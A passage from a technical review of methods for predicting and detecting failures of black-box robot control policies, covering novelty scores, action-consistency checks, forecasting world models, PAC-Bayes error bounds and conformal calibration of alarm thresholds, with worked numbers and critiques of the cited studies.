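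FIPER makes f slightly larger than the target so that it can fit the training data well. Both networks take as input the output of the policy's own encoder, which stays fixed. The idea is that the encoder has learned to keep what matters for choosing actions, so a change that doesn't affect its output is less likely to cause a failure. The same technique works from outside the policy with a general-purpose encoder, but it may respond to many changes that wouldn't affect the policy.

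#### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking failures

Agia tested how often novelty is harmless by having two simulated robots close a box whose dimensions fell outside the policy's training data. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs. Three detectors that compared image features with those of past successes raised an alarm in every successful run, correctly flagging the box as unusual even though the policy could handle it.

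Policies also fail in ordinary scenes. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the policy failed in 23% of runs without any change to the conditions. Small differences in the grip can decide whether such a run succeeds, and the camera may not show them. Failures were also hard to see when Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot poured coffee beans, because the spilled beans took up little of the image and the robot's actions could look normal even when some beans missed the bowl. Their progress estimate scored 0.26 on this task, much worse than guessing.

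A novelty score can still rise once something has visibly gone wrong. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumps when the square slips out of the gripper or a hammer falls. A jump that late may be useful for calling a person to pick up the hammer, but a fallback would have no time to prevent the drop.

#### What FAIL-Detect achieved

Xu and colleagues compared several scores based only on data from successful runs. The best score uses a flow network, which learns to turn observations from those runs into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The network tends to map unfamiliar observations far from the centre of that distribution, so the squared distance from the centre serves as the novelty score. A second stage sets an alarm threshold that changes during the run.

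The tests of FAIL-Detect covered four simulated tasks and a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that didn't, so guessing gives 50%. The best score in each test had an average accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a buyer can expect, because a buyer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best. The flow-based score was the most consistent, ranking among the top three in 12 of 16 simulated comparisons and 10 of 12 on the robot.

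At 75% accuracy, a detector might miss a quarter of all failures and stop a quarter of successful runs. That could help a robot that folds towels, but a 25% missed-failure rate is five times the 5% rate in the earlier examples.

### Inconsistent and uncertain actions

Agia's Sentinel combines the vision-language model with STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent with each other. The policies it monitors plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. At each step, STAC samples many plans and compares their distribution over the overlapping period with the distribution from the step before. The difference is large if, for example, the robot planned to pass an obstacle on the left and now plans to pass it on the right. STAC adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold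 set from successful runs.

This worked well in the box task, where STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm on 94% of successful runs. But a policy can act consistently and still fail, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. On tests dominated by such failures, STAC detected only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% but increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm. The vision-language model took about 14 seconds to answer, which is too slow for anything urgent. Agia says that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

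Other researchers had less success with STAC. It scored 0.48 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, no better than guessing. In Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC took 1.45 seconds to draw 256 samples at each step, while their flow-based score took about 0.04 seconds. In nearly all of their simulated tests, STAC raised its alarms after a successful run would have finished. A buyer should therefore test STAC on the policy in question before relying on it.

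FIPER combines its novelty score with a measure of how undecided the policy is. It draws many action sequences, divides the space of possible gripper positions into small boxes and counts how many samples fall into each box. If p is the share of samples in a box, the entropy is

−Σ p × log₂ p,

summed over the boxes. Suppose there are 16 samples. If 8 go left of an obstacle and 8 go right, each group in a single box, the entropy is 1. If all 16 fall into different boxes, it is 4. The variance, a more common measure of spread, would be high in the first case too, even though both options may be perfectly good. FIPER adds the entropy over the planned time steps and over a short window of recent plans. It raises an alarm only when both the entropy and the novelty score are high, so that an unusual scene alone doesn't stop the robot.

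The tests of FIPER covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Training and calibration used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. FIPER's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for the best competing method. It detected 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length, but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. The entropy measure alone reached 74% accuracy, which is encouraging for someone who can query a policy but not inspect its internals.

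These results come from a threshold that FIPER's false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, FIPER was equally accurate but detected only 72% of failures and raised alarms later, at 47% of the maximum run length.

### Forecasting what the camera will see

Mao and colleagues try to predict failures from images with a learned world model, without knowing how the robot moves or how its camera works. The simplest version predicts directly from recent images whether the robot will be safe k steps later. In another version, an encoder compresses the recent images, a forecaster predicts the compressed images at later steps, and an evaluator judges whether the predicted situation is safe. Both versions can be trained from outside the controller, using its images, actions and outcomes.

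Separating the forecaster from the evaluator lets the forecaster learn from every recorded run, including the uneventful ones, while only the evaluator needs safety labels. Mao and colleagues tested versions with and without a forecaster on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical racing cars. The version with a forecaster was better at predicting far ahead. They also found that, over long periods, it was easier to predict a well-calibrated probability of safety than to give a yes-or-no answer.

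The forecasts get worse the further ahead they go, because each error affects the next prediction. Eventually the forecast images can look unlike any real image, and an evaluator trained on real images may evaluate them incorrectly. Mao and colleagues therefore adjust the evaluator while it runs. They make several altered copies of a forecast image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, then change the evaluator's weights slightly to make its output more confident and consistent across the copies. This requires no new labels, but a consistent output can still be wrong. The calibration runs must also go through the same adjustment, or the threshold will be calibrated for a different predictor from the one in use.

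### Errors that spoil the data

Data can leak between the sets even if the engineer splits it by environment. FIPER's guarantee strictly requires separate runs for training the novelty score and for calibration, but FIPER used the same runs for both because this worked well in its experiments. If f fits those runs unusually closely, their scores will be lower than those of new successful runs, and the threshold will be too low, causing extra false alarms. FIPER also used the window length and type of threshold that gave the best results across all its test environments. It did this for every method, so the ranking may be fair, but the reported accuracies are probably higher than they would be on a new task.

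Frames recorded after a failure cause a different problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues mark the moment of failure by hand and label every later frame as a failure. This is reasonable for testing whether a detector recognises that something has gone wrong, but training a predictor on those frames mostly teaches it to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a mug on the floor. The training data should end at the failure, and the positive labels should go on frames before it.

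A run's length can also reveal its outcome. A robot that succeeds stops early, while one that fails often continues until the time limit. Any score that accumulates over time will then be higher in failing runs, even if it measures nothing useful. In FIPER's experiments, cumulative scores did much better on tasks where failing runs lasted much longer, and they raised alarms late. A simple check is to measure how well elapsed time alone separates successful runs from failing ones.

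Good policies rarely fail, so collecting enough failures takes many runs. If a policy fails in 2% of runs, an engineer needs about 1,500 runs to collect 30 failures. Xu and colleagues' real robot failed only twice in 50 attempts at folding a towel in ordinary conditions, so the measured detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Mao and colleagues balance their training data by resampling until safe and unsafe examples are equally common. This stops a classifier from learning to predict "safe" every time, but it adds no new failures to the data. Resampling also has to come after the data is split, because otherwise copies of the same failure may end up in both the training and test sets.

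Xu and colleagues noticed that many successful runs in unfamiliar conditions were slow or jerky, and suggest that some of them should perhaps count as failures. They may be right, but a new definition of failure has to apply to every run, including those that raised no alarm. Relabelling only the runs that set off an alarm would make any detector look better.

The supplier may also update the policy after the engineer has collected her rollouts, and she may not notice, because she can't inspect the weights. She can store a few hundred observations with the policy's actions and rerun the policy on them from time to time. If a deterministic policy returns different actions, it has changed. Matching actions don't rule out a change in situations the stored observations don't cover, so she should also ask the supplier for a version number and a promise not to update without notice.

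## Training a predictor with a proven error bound

A predictor usually makes fewer mistakes on the labelled rollouts used to train it than on new ones, because training fits it to those particular runs. Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory to bound the difference. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the error rate on new rollouts is within a known margin of the error rate on the training rollouts, unless the training rollouts happen to be unrepresentative.

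Many older error bounds hold for every network that training could have produced, including the worst. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, note that this makes it hard to get a bound below 1. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative because an error rate never exceeds 1. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far training moved the network from its starting point, so it can be much tighter when the starting point was good.

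### Treating each environment as one example

PAC-Bayes theory was developed for supervised learning, where each example is an input with a correct label and each prediction gets a loss between 0 and 1. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied it to robots by treating a whole environment as one input. Farid and colleagues do the same for failure predictors, where the loss is 0 if the predictor was right about the whole rollout and 1 if it was wrong. The theorem for supervised learning then applies without a new proof. The policy affects only the loss, so its weights do not appear in the calculation.

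In the earlier work, Majumdar and colleagues trained the policy itself this way. They used 1,000 simulated environments to train a policy that steers a drone around obstacles, and guaranteed that it would avoid collisions in at least 88.6% of new environments on average. In tests on a real drone, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The guarantee applies only to policies trained by this method. Farid and colleagues applied the bound to a predictor instead, so that people who bought their policy from someone else could also use it.

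Farid and colleagues assume the policy is deterministic, but many current policies choose actions partly at random. Majumdar and colleagues show that randomness outside the designer's control, such as gusts of wind, doesn't loosen the bound if it is independent of what the designer is training. The same argument should cover a policy's own random choices, because the engineer who trains the predictor doesn't control those either.

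### Two rounds of training

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over predictors. Farid and colleagues give each weight in the predictor's network a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean and spread. Drawing a value for every weight produces one predictor. The prior is the distribution the engineer has before she looks at the data used for the bound, and the posterior is the one she ends up with. The bound holds for any prior, but a poor prior makes it loose.

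For the drone, the procedure has four steps:

1. They train the prior on 10,000 environments.
2. They run the policy in another 10,000 environments and store the images and outcomes.
3. Starting from the prior, they repeatedly draw a predictor, apply it to the stored runs, and adjust the means and spreads to reduce its error plus a penalty for moving away from the prior.
4. They freeze the posterior and compute the bound from the second set of environments.

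The predictor does not affect the policy's behavior, so the same stored runs can be used to test every predictor drawn. Testing thousands of predictors takes computing time but no additional flights.

The engineer has to fit the prior and compute the bound on separate sets of environments. If she used the same runs for both, the posterior could equal the prior and so incur no penalty for differing from it, even if the predictor had only memorised how each run ended.

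In step 3, Farid and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 error with a smooth measure, because the training program can't tell from a 0-or-1 error which small change would help. The smooth measure compares the prediction at each moment with the label a chosen number of steps later. They can also give missed failures more weight. The final bound uses the original 0-or-1 error, so it remains valid even if a badly chosen smooth measure produces a poor predictor.

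### The bound, term by term

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the second set of environments,

expected error ≤ measured error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

- The expected error is the chance that a predictor drawn from the posterior is wrong about a new environment.
- The measured error is the average error of such predictors on the stored runs.
- N is the number of environments in the second set.
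- δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky data set.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. It is zero if they are the same.

If the engineer has 1,000 ready-made predictors, gives each the same prior probability, and picks the one that does best on the stored runs, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With a million candidates, the divergence would double, reflecting the greater chance that the best one did well by luck.

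If the spread of each weight in a neural network stays the same, the divergence is half the sum of the squared changes in the means, each measured in units of the prior's spread. A divergence of 50 could mean that 100 weights each moved by one standard deviation, or 10,000 weights by a tenth of one. A network whose weights have to move far to fit the stored runs may be memorising them, so it gets a larger penalty.

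With 10,000 environments, a divergence of 50 and a 1% risk of an unlucky data set, the term 2√N/δ is 20,000, and its logarithm is about 9.9. Adding 50 and dividing by 2N, which is also 20,000, gives 0.0030, whose square root is about 0.055. If the measured error is 10%, the expected error is therefore at most about 15.5%.

Cutting the risk of an unlucky data set from 1% to 0.01% raises the penalty only from 0.055 to 0.057. A divergence of 500 would raise it to 0.16, and using only 1,000 environments would raise it to 0.17. To halve the penalty, the engineer needs about four times as many environments.

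She can't average over every predictor the posterior could produce, so she draws a large sample and allows for sampling error. With the formula that Majumdar and colleagues use, 100,000 draws with an average error of 10% would give an upper limit of about 10.3%, with an additional 1% risk that the limit is wrong.

Majumdar and colleagues also use a tighter version of the bound, which helps most when the measured error is small. With the same 10,000 environments and divergence of 50, it lowers the limit from 15.5% to 13.6% when the measured error is 10%, and from 7.5% to 3.9% when the measured error is 2%. Farid and colleagues use the simpler version for total error.

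#### Is the second round worth it?

A simpler option is to stop after the first round, freeze one predictor and test it on the second 10,000 environments. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.015 at the same 1% risk. The PAC-Bayes penalty for the same data is at least 0.022, even if the posterior stays equal to the prior. The second round of training therefore improves the bound only if it reduces the error by more than the difference, which is about 4 percentage points at a divergence of 50. Such a reduction is most likely when the first round had too little data to train a good predictor.

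### Why total error can hide missed failures

The bound above limits the overall error rate, which counts a missed failure and a false alarm equally. Farid and colleagues use a toy example to show how this can go wrong. Each environment has an observation o and a hidden disturbance ε, both equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The policy fails if o + ε is at least a threshold c, and the predictor sees only o.

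To make as few errors as possible, the predictor should warn only when failure is more likely than success. If c is 1, the policy fails in 12.5% of runs. Even when o is 0.8, the chance of failure is only 40%, so a warning would be wrong more often than right. The best predictor therefore never warns, so it is correct in 87.5% of runs but misses every failure. More data wouldn't help, because 12.5% is already the lowest possible error rate.

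Farid and colleagues' solution is to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates,

(1 − λ) × missed-failure rate + λ × false-alarm rate,

where the engineer chooses λ between 0 and 1. Total error is the special case in which λ equals the share of runs that succeed. In the toy example, this gives the missed-failure rate a weight of only 0.125. If the engineer gives both rates equal weight, the best predictor warns whenever o is above 0.25. It then detects about 94% of failures and raises false alarms in 29% of successful runs. Its total error is 27%, more than twice that of the predictor that never warns, but it is far more useful if failures are dangerous.

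Bounding each kind of error separately has a precedent outside robotics. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) bounds a table of error rates, calculated separately for each true class so good results on common classes can't hide bad results on rare ones.

### A bound on missed failures

The PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't apply directly to the weighted sum. It requires an error for each run that doesn't depend on the other runs, but the missed-failure rate is divided by the number of failures, which varies from one data set to the next. Farid and colleagues solve this with what they call a class-conditional bound.

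The idea is simplest for missed failures alone, with λ set to 0. The ordinary theorem limits the share of all runs that are missed failures. Dividing that limit by the share of runs that fail gives a limit on the missed-failure rate. The true share is unknown, so they use an estimate p that is very unlikely to be too high. When failures are the less common outcome, the result is

missed-failure rate ≤ measured rate + (5/3)√[(1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)] + R/p,

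where R is the penalty from the ordinary bound. The middle term allows for not knowing exactly how often the policy fails. The last term is the ordinary penalty, enlarged because failures are only part of the data. This formula follows the proof in the paper's appendix. The theorem in the main text omits a factor on the left-hand side, and without that factor it limits only the share of all runs that are missed failures, which is a much weaker result.

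The enlarged penalty makes the bound useless when failures are rare. With the same 10,000 runs, divergence of 50 and δ of 1%, the two added terms come to about 0.15 if half the runs fail, 0.29 if a quarter fail, 0.66 if a tenth fail and 5.9 if 1% fail. A missed-failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound in the last case is uninformative even if the predictor detected all 100 failures in the data, and it would remain so with a divergence of zero. These figures treat the failure share as known, so the real bounds would be slightly worse.

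The middle term depends mainly on the number of failures, which is consistent with Farid and colleagues' remark that a given confidence level requires only a fixed number of examples of the rarer outcome. The remark is not true of R/p. To bring the added terms down to 0.15 at a 1% failure rate, the engineer would need about 17 million runs, including 170,000 failures. At a 50% failure rate, 5,000 failures are enough.

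She can reduce the penalty by applying the ordinary theorem only to the failing runs. These runs are an independent sample of the environments where the policy fails, so the theorem still holds, with N as the number of failures. For 100 failures and a divergence of 50, the penalty falls from 5.9 to 0.54, which is still too large for a safety layer. Conformal prediction, the method behind Luo and colleagues' driver warnings, needs far fewer failures, but its guarantee holds only on average.

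A predictor is harder to certify the more often the policy succeeds. In their experiments, Farid and colleagues tested policies that succeeded in at most about 87.5% of runs. They acknowledge that for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, a meaningful guarantee may require a very large number of runs or further assumptions.

### Tests with the drone and the robot arm

Farid and colleagues tested the method on two drone policies and three policies for the arm that lifts mugs. One drone policy flew mostly straight paths among randomly placed obstacles, while the other flew curved paths and faced the additional hidden obstacles. The three arm policies were one network saved at different points in training so that they would fail at different rates.

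| Setting | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on predictor's total error | Predictor's error in simulation | Predictor's errors in physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
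| Arm, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

In simulation, all five error rates are 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points below their bounds. At a 1% risk, the smallest possible penalty is 2.2 points for the drone's 10,000 environments and 3.1 points for the arm's 5,000. It is therefore likely that the posteriors stayed close to their priors and that most of the learning happened in the first round. If so, freezing a predictor after the first round and testing it on the second set might have given similar bounds.

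A predictor can satisfy these bounds on total error and still miss a large share of failures. The best arm policy fails in 12.4% of runs, so a predictor could miss 70% of those failures with a total error of 8.7%. The corresponding figures for the drone are about 51% with random obstacles and 30% with hidden ones. Farid and colleagues therefore computed separate bounds on missed failures and false alarms for the drone and the middle arm policy, while varying the weight on missed failures during training. The rates measured in simulation followed these bounds closely, with the drone's rates estimated from 20,000 new environments.

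#### The flights

In the 15 flights among random obstacles, the predictor predicted both crashes and raised one false alarm. In the 15 flights with hidden obstacles, it predicted all nine crashes and raised two false alarms.

Eleven crashes are too few to establish a low missed-failure rate. A predictor that misses 24% of crashes would still have about a 5% chance of catching 11 in a row. The flights are also weak evidence about total error. At 95% confidence, one error in 15 flights is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28%, and two errors with up to about 36%. Both figures are more than twice the proven bounds. The flights could have revealed a very poor simulator, but they couldn't confirm a bound of 12.8%.

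#### The mugs

For the arm, Farid and colleagues used 50 digital mugs of different shapes and varied their size, colour and position. They added noise to the simulated camera images to make them more realistic. Each attempt has five steps, and the gripper closes at the last one. The gripper can't reach a mug in the first two steps, so they trained the predictor only on the final three. They used 5,000 environments for the prior, another 5,000 for the posterior and another 5,000 for testing.

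They then tested each policy 30 times on a real arm with 18 real mugs. Across the 90 trials, the predictor detected 21 of 23 failures and raised false alarms in 8 of 67 successful attempts. For the weakest policy, the conference version lists 11 correct alarms, 15 correctly predicted successes, 3 false alarms and 1 missed failure. Another online version lists 1 correct alarm instead of 11, which must be a misprint because the counts would then add up to 20 instead of 30.

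The middle policy made 4 errors in 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above its bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials and differences between real and simulated camera images may be responsible. Chance alone is enough to explain the result. Thirty trials would produce at least four errors more than half the time if the true error rate were exactly 13.0%, and about 36% of the time if it were 10.1%, as in simulation. As with the drone, the theorem covers only the simulated environments.

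The arm trials provide little evidence about whether the alarms came early enough to help. In one of the paper's examples, the predictor raises its alarm at the last step, just before a gripper finger hits the rim of the mug. This counts as a correct prediction, but a fallback would have had very little time to stop the arm.

### One predictor or an average over many

The bound limits the average error of predictors drawn at random from the posterior. Suppose that 90% of those predictors are wrong in 5% of runs and the other 10% are wrong in 60%. The average error is then 10.5%, which is also the chance of an error in each run if the robot draws a new predictor every time. But if a company draws one predictor and installs it permanently, there is a 10% chance that it will be wrong in 60% of runs.

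Farid and colleagues drew predictors at random for the arm trials, as the theorem assumes. For the flights, they selected a single predictor for each setting, using the posterior with the tightest bound on total error. This choice of posterior is valid if all the candidates started from the same prior, because the bound then holds for every posterior. Using a single predictor is harder to justify, since the theorem covers only the average over the posterior.

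Disintegrated PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a single drawn predictor. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces them to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007. Viallard and colleagues developed a version practical for training neural networks, in which δ covers both an unlucky data set and an unlucky draw of the predictor.

This change increases the penalty moderately. The bound measures distance with the Rényi divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the Rényi divergence is twice as large if training shifts the weights without changing their spreads. In the example with 10,000 environments and a divergence of 50, the penalty would then rise from 0.055 to about 0.078. An engineer who wants to install one fixed predictor can use this kind of bound or test her chosen predictor on fresh environments.

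### New environments from the same distribution

The theorem still requires new environments to come from the same distribution as the N environments used to compute the bound. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a tutorial on other robot-learning methods that briefly covers PAC-Bayes bounds, describes how the data are generated as central to a meaningful guarantee. Choosing a smaller δ doesn't protect against a change of distribution, because δ accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

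Farid and colleagues suggest extending their method to other distributions with distributionally robust bounds, which cover every distribution within a stated distance of the original. Majumdar and colleagues had already proposed such an extension for policies. Herceg and Antunes (2026) proved such a bound in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* and applied it to controllers for linear systems, which are much simpler than a drone with a camera. In a simulated test with shifted disturbances, the true cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at every data size they tried but stayed within their adjusted bound.

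Other researchers have approached the problem without PAC-Bayes theory. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) calculates how far confidence in a bound on a policy's performance falls when simulation differs from reality. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that Farid and colleagues studied only new environments from the training distribution, and uses conformal prediction to adapt a policy's behaviour when conditions change. None of these works extends Farid and colleagues' bound on missed failures to a new distribution.

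## Setting the alarm threshold from a small number of failures

The PAC-Bayes bound on missed failures needs thousands of failing runs to be useful, but an engineer can set an alarm threshold with a weaker guarantee from a few dozen. The predictor has to output a score instead of a yes or no, and the alarm sounds when the score falls below the threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using the scores of recorded cases. It uses only the order of a new case's score relative to the recorded ones, so it works with any score and any distribution.

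### Ranking a new failure among the old ones

Luo and colleagues use a safety score, where a higher number means that a situation looks safer. Their calibration has four steps:

1. Collect cases that played no part in training the predictor, and keep only those that ended in failure.
2. Record the safety score that the predictor gave each one before the failure.
3. For a new case, count how many of the recorded failures have a lower score.
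4. Stay silent only if nearly all of them do. Otherwise, warn.

Their cases are single moments, but the method also works for whole rollouts if we give each rollout the lowest score it reaches while an alarm would still help.

With 30 recorded failures and a 5% target, the system stays silent only if the new case has a higher safety score than all 30. Suppose the new case is going to fail. If it and the recorded failures are exchangeable, each of the 31 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the system misses the new failure with probability 1/31, or about 3.2%. Ties don't raise this probability if the system warns whenever the new case ties for the highest score.

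By the same argument, the threshold can't be any looser. If the system also stayed silent when one recorded failure looked safer than the new case, the probability of a miss would double to 2/31, or 6.5%. With 39 failures, that looser rule would give 2/40, or exactly 5%.

For a 5% target, the smallest usable number of failures is 19, because 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. Luo and colleagues prove that with n failures and a target of ε, any rule that relies only on the ranking must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (n + 1)ε of safe cases. For a 5% target, this minimum is 45% with 10 failures and zero with 19. With 19, the false-alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

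With so few failures, one unusual case can determine the threshold. A successful run mislabeled as a failure will probably have a high safety score, and the system will then warn about nearly every run that scores lower. The engineer can correct the label if she checks every label by the same rule, but she can't drop a genuine failure just because its score is high, since it may be the only example of a kind of failure the predictor has trouble detecting.

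### Results for driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes (952 scenes from Boston and Singapore) and about 16,000 scenes from the ride-hailing company Lyft. An existing program predicted where other road users would go, and the safety score was the predicted distance to the nearest one, adjusted so that anything in the car's path counted as closer. They took one trajectory from each scene because trajectories from the same scene resemble each other. They defined "unsafe" as another road user actually coming within a chosen distance of the car, so the results concern close approaches rather than crashes.

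Each data set had about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Averaged over 100 random splits, the missed-failure rate stayed within the proven limit, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

The second test used a network that estimates whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. On a data set of synthetic objects, a 5% target gave a missed-failure rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. With a 10% target, the missed-failure rate was 10% and the false-alarm rate was 4%. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The missed-failure rate still met its target, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of successful grasps. An engineer can't tell a good predictor from a random one using only a conformal bound on misses, and should also ask for the false-alarm rate.

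Missed-failure rates also vary a good deal around their averages. For the Lyft data, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0019 in the missed-failure rate at a 4% target and describe such variances as very low. The corresponding standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Some of that spread comes from having few unsafe cases in each test set, but some comes from differences between calibration sets, and a company that calibrates once depends on whichever set it happened to collect.

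### How often 30 failures give a bad threshold

The threshold is set at the safety score of the safest-looking of the 30 recorded failures. The system will miss more than 5% of future failures if none of the 30 is among the safest-looking 5% of all failures the policy could have, and less than 5% otherwise. Each recorded failure has a 95% chance of falling outside that group, so the chance of an unlucky set in which all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

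About one engineer in five who follows the procedure correctly will therefore install a system that misses more than 5% of failures, and about one in 24 will install one that misses more than 10%. The average miss rate is still 3.2% because most calibration sets do better, and half give a rate below 2.3%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula, a beta distribution, for how the true rate varies between calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the formula is exact when scores never tie and a conservative limit otherwise.

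An engineer who wants 95% confidence in her threshold needs enough failures to bring that 21% down to 5%. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, she needs 59 failures and a threshold that catches all of them. For 99% confidence she needs 90. If she lets the threshold miss the safest-looking failure, perhaps because catching it would cause too many false alarms, she needs 93 for 95% confidence. With 30 failures, all caught, she can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

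These numbers conflict with Luo and colleagues' argument that a high-confidence guarantee needs a number of failures proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted miss rate, while their method, conformal prediction, needs only about 1/ε. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence requires 600 failures even if the system catches every one. The exact binomial calculation requires 59. For a 1% miss rate, the figures are about 15,000 and 299. The exact figure rises about fivefold when the permitted miss rate falls fivefold, so it also grows in proportion to 1/ε.

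Hoeffding's inequality requires far more failures than necessary here because it allows for as much random variation as a 50% error rate would produce, and rare errors vary much less. The 1/ε² rule is more accurate when the real miss rate is just under the limit, because distinguishing 4.9% from 5% takes many failures at any confidence level. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had already given both calculations and called the Hoeffding version "somewhat crude". His binomial version also covers a threshold chosen from the same failures, so the engineer doesn't need a second set to check it. Luo and colleagues are right that an average guarantee takes less data, but at 95% confidence it reduces the number of failures needed by a factor of about three (from 59 to 19), not thirty.

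The high-confidence guarantee also requires the recorded failures to be independent, not just exchangeable, because the calculation with 0.95³⁰ multiplies probabilities.

#### Predictors that only say yes or no

Ranking doesn't help with a predictor that outputs only "failure" or "no failure". If such a predictor misses even one of the 30 recorded failures, the only rule that catches all 30 is to warn every time, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the warnings useless.

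Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show that several recent works on robot safety misread a guarantee from conformal prediction. Those works recorded only whether each run was safe, applied the high-confidence version of the method, and treated the result as a limit on the failure rate. But the theorem guarantees only that a set of predicted outcomes will usually contain the true one, and a set containing both "safe" and "unsafe" always does. When the true failure rate is above the limit, the method meets this guarantee by producing that uninformative set often enough. In the remaining cases it predicts "safe" alone, and an engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that the failure rate is below the limit.

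Coppola and Mazo recommend an older tool, the confidence interval for a proportion. Clopper and Pearson's 1934 version is valid for any sample size. For example, if a yes-or-no predictor misses 2 out of 100 new failures, it gives an upper limit of about 6.2% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. This is also the simplest way to certify a predictor whose threshold someone else has already set.

### Limiting misses and false alarms together

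A threshold that catches enough failures may still raise too many false alarms, and the calculations above would not reveal this. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that can limit missed failures and false alarms at once. The engineer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data, then treats each one as unacceptable until the data show otherwise.

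The evidence for a threshold is a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. Each threshold gets one p-value for missed failures and one for false alarms. The test uses the larger one because a threshold has to meet both limits. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of thresholds tested.

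Suppose the engineer has 200 failing runs and 800 successful ones, and wants a missed-failure rate of at most 5% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. She accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad threshold and tests three candidates, so each needs a p-value of 1.67% or less.

| Threshold | Missed failures | p-value | False alarms | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 of 200 | 0.04% | 100 of 800 | 99% | Rejected |
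| Middle | 3 of 200 | 0.9% | 58 of 800 | 0.4% | Approved |
| Relaxed | 9 of 200 | 45% | 30 of 800 | below 0.1% | Rejected |

The relaxed threshold missed 4.5% of failures, which is under the limit, but a threshold with a true miss rate of 5% would do that well nearly half the time. If several thresholds pass, she can choose any of them, even by using the same data again, because the guarantee covers all of them together.

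The procedure sometimes returns no threshold. With only 30 failures, even a threshold that caught every one would have a p-value of 21%, which is too high to pass. With three candidate thresholds, the engineer needs at least 80 failures. An empty result means either that the predictor can't meet both limits or that there are too few runs to tell, and she can find out which by collecting more runs. Conformal calibration on failures gives no such signal, because it always returns a threshold, if necessary one that warns constantly.

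The choice of p-value matters as much here as it did for the 59 failures. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) restates the procedure with a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality as one option. For the middle threshold's 3 misses, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 61% instead of the exact binomial value of 0.9%, so the engineer would reject a good threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial p-value for yes-or-no errors.

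They also describe how to avoid the Bonferroni penalty. The engineer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. If she were limiting only missed failures, she would start from the most cautious threshold. If she also limits false alarms, this order fails at once because the most cautious threshold has the most false alarms, so she needs separate data to find a promising starting point.

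In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited both the share of ordinary images that a system rejected as unfamiliar and its error rate on the rest. They allowed a 10% chance of breaking these limits, and one version of the procedure broke them in 10% of 1,000 random data splits. The guarantee was therefore accurate, with little unnecessary caution, but they had 8,000 calibration images, far more than the number of failures available in most robot projects.

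### Calibrating with failures that a person has flagged

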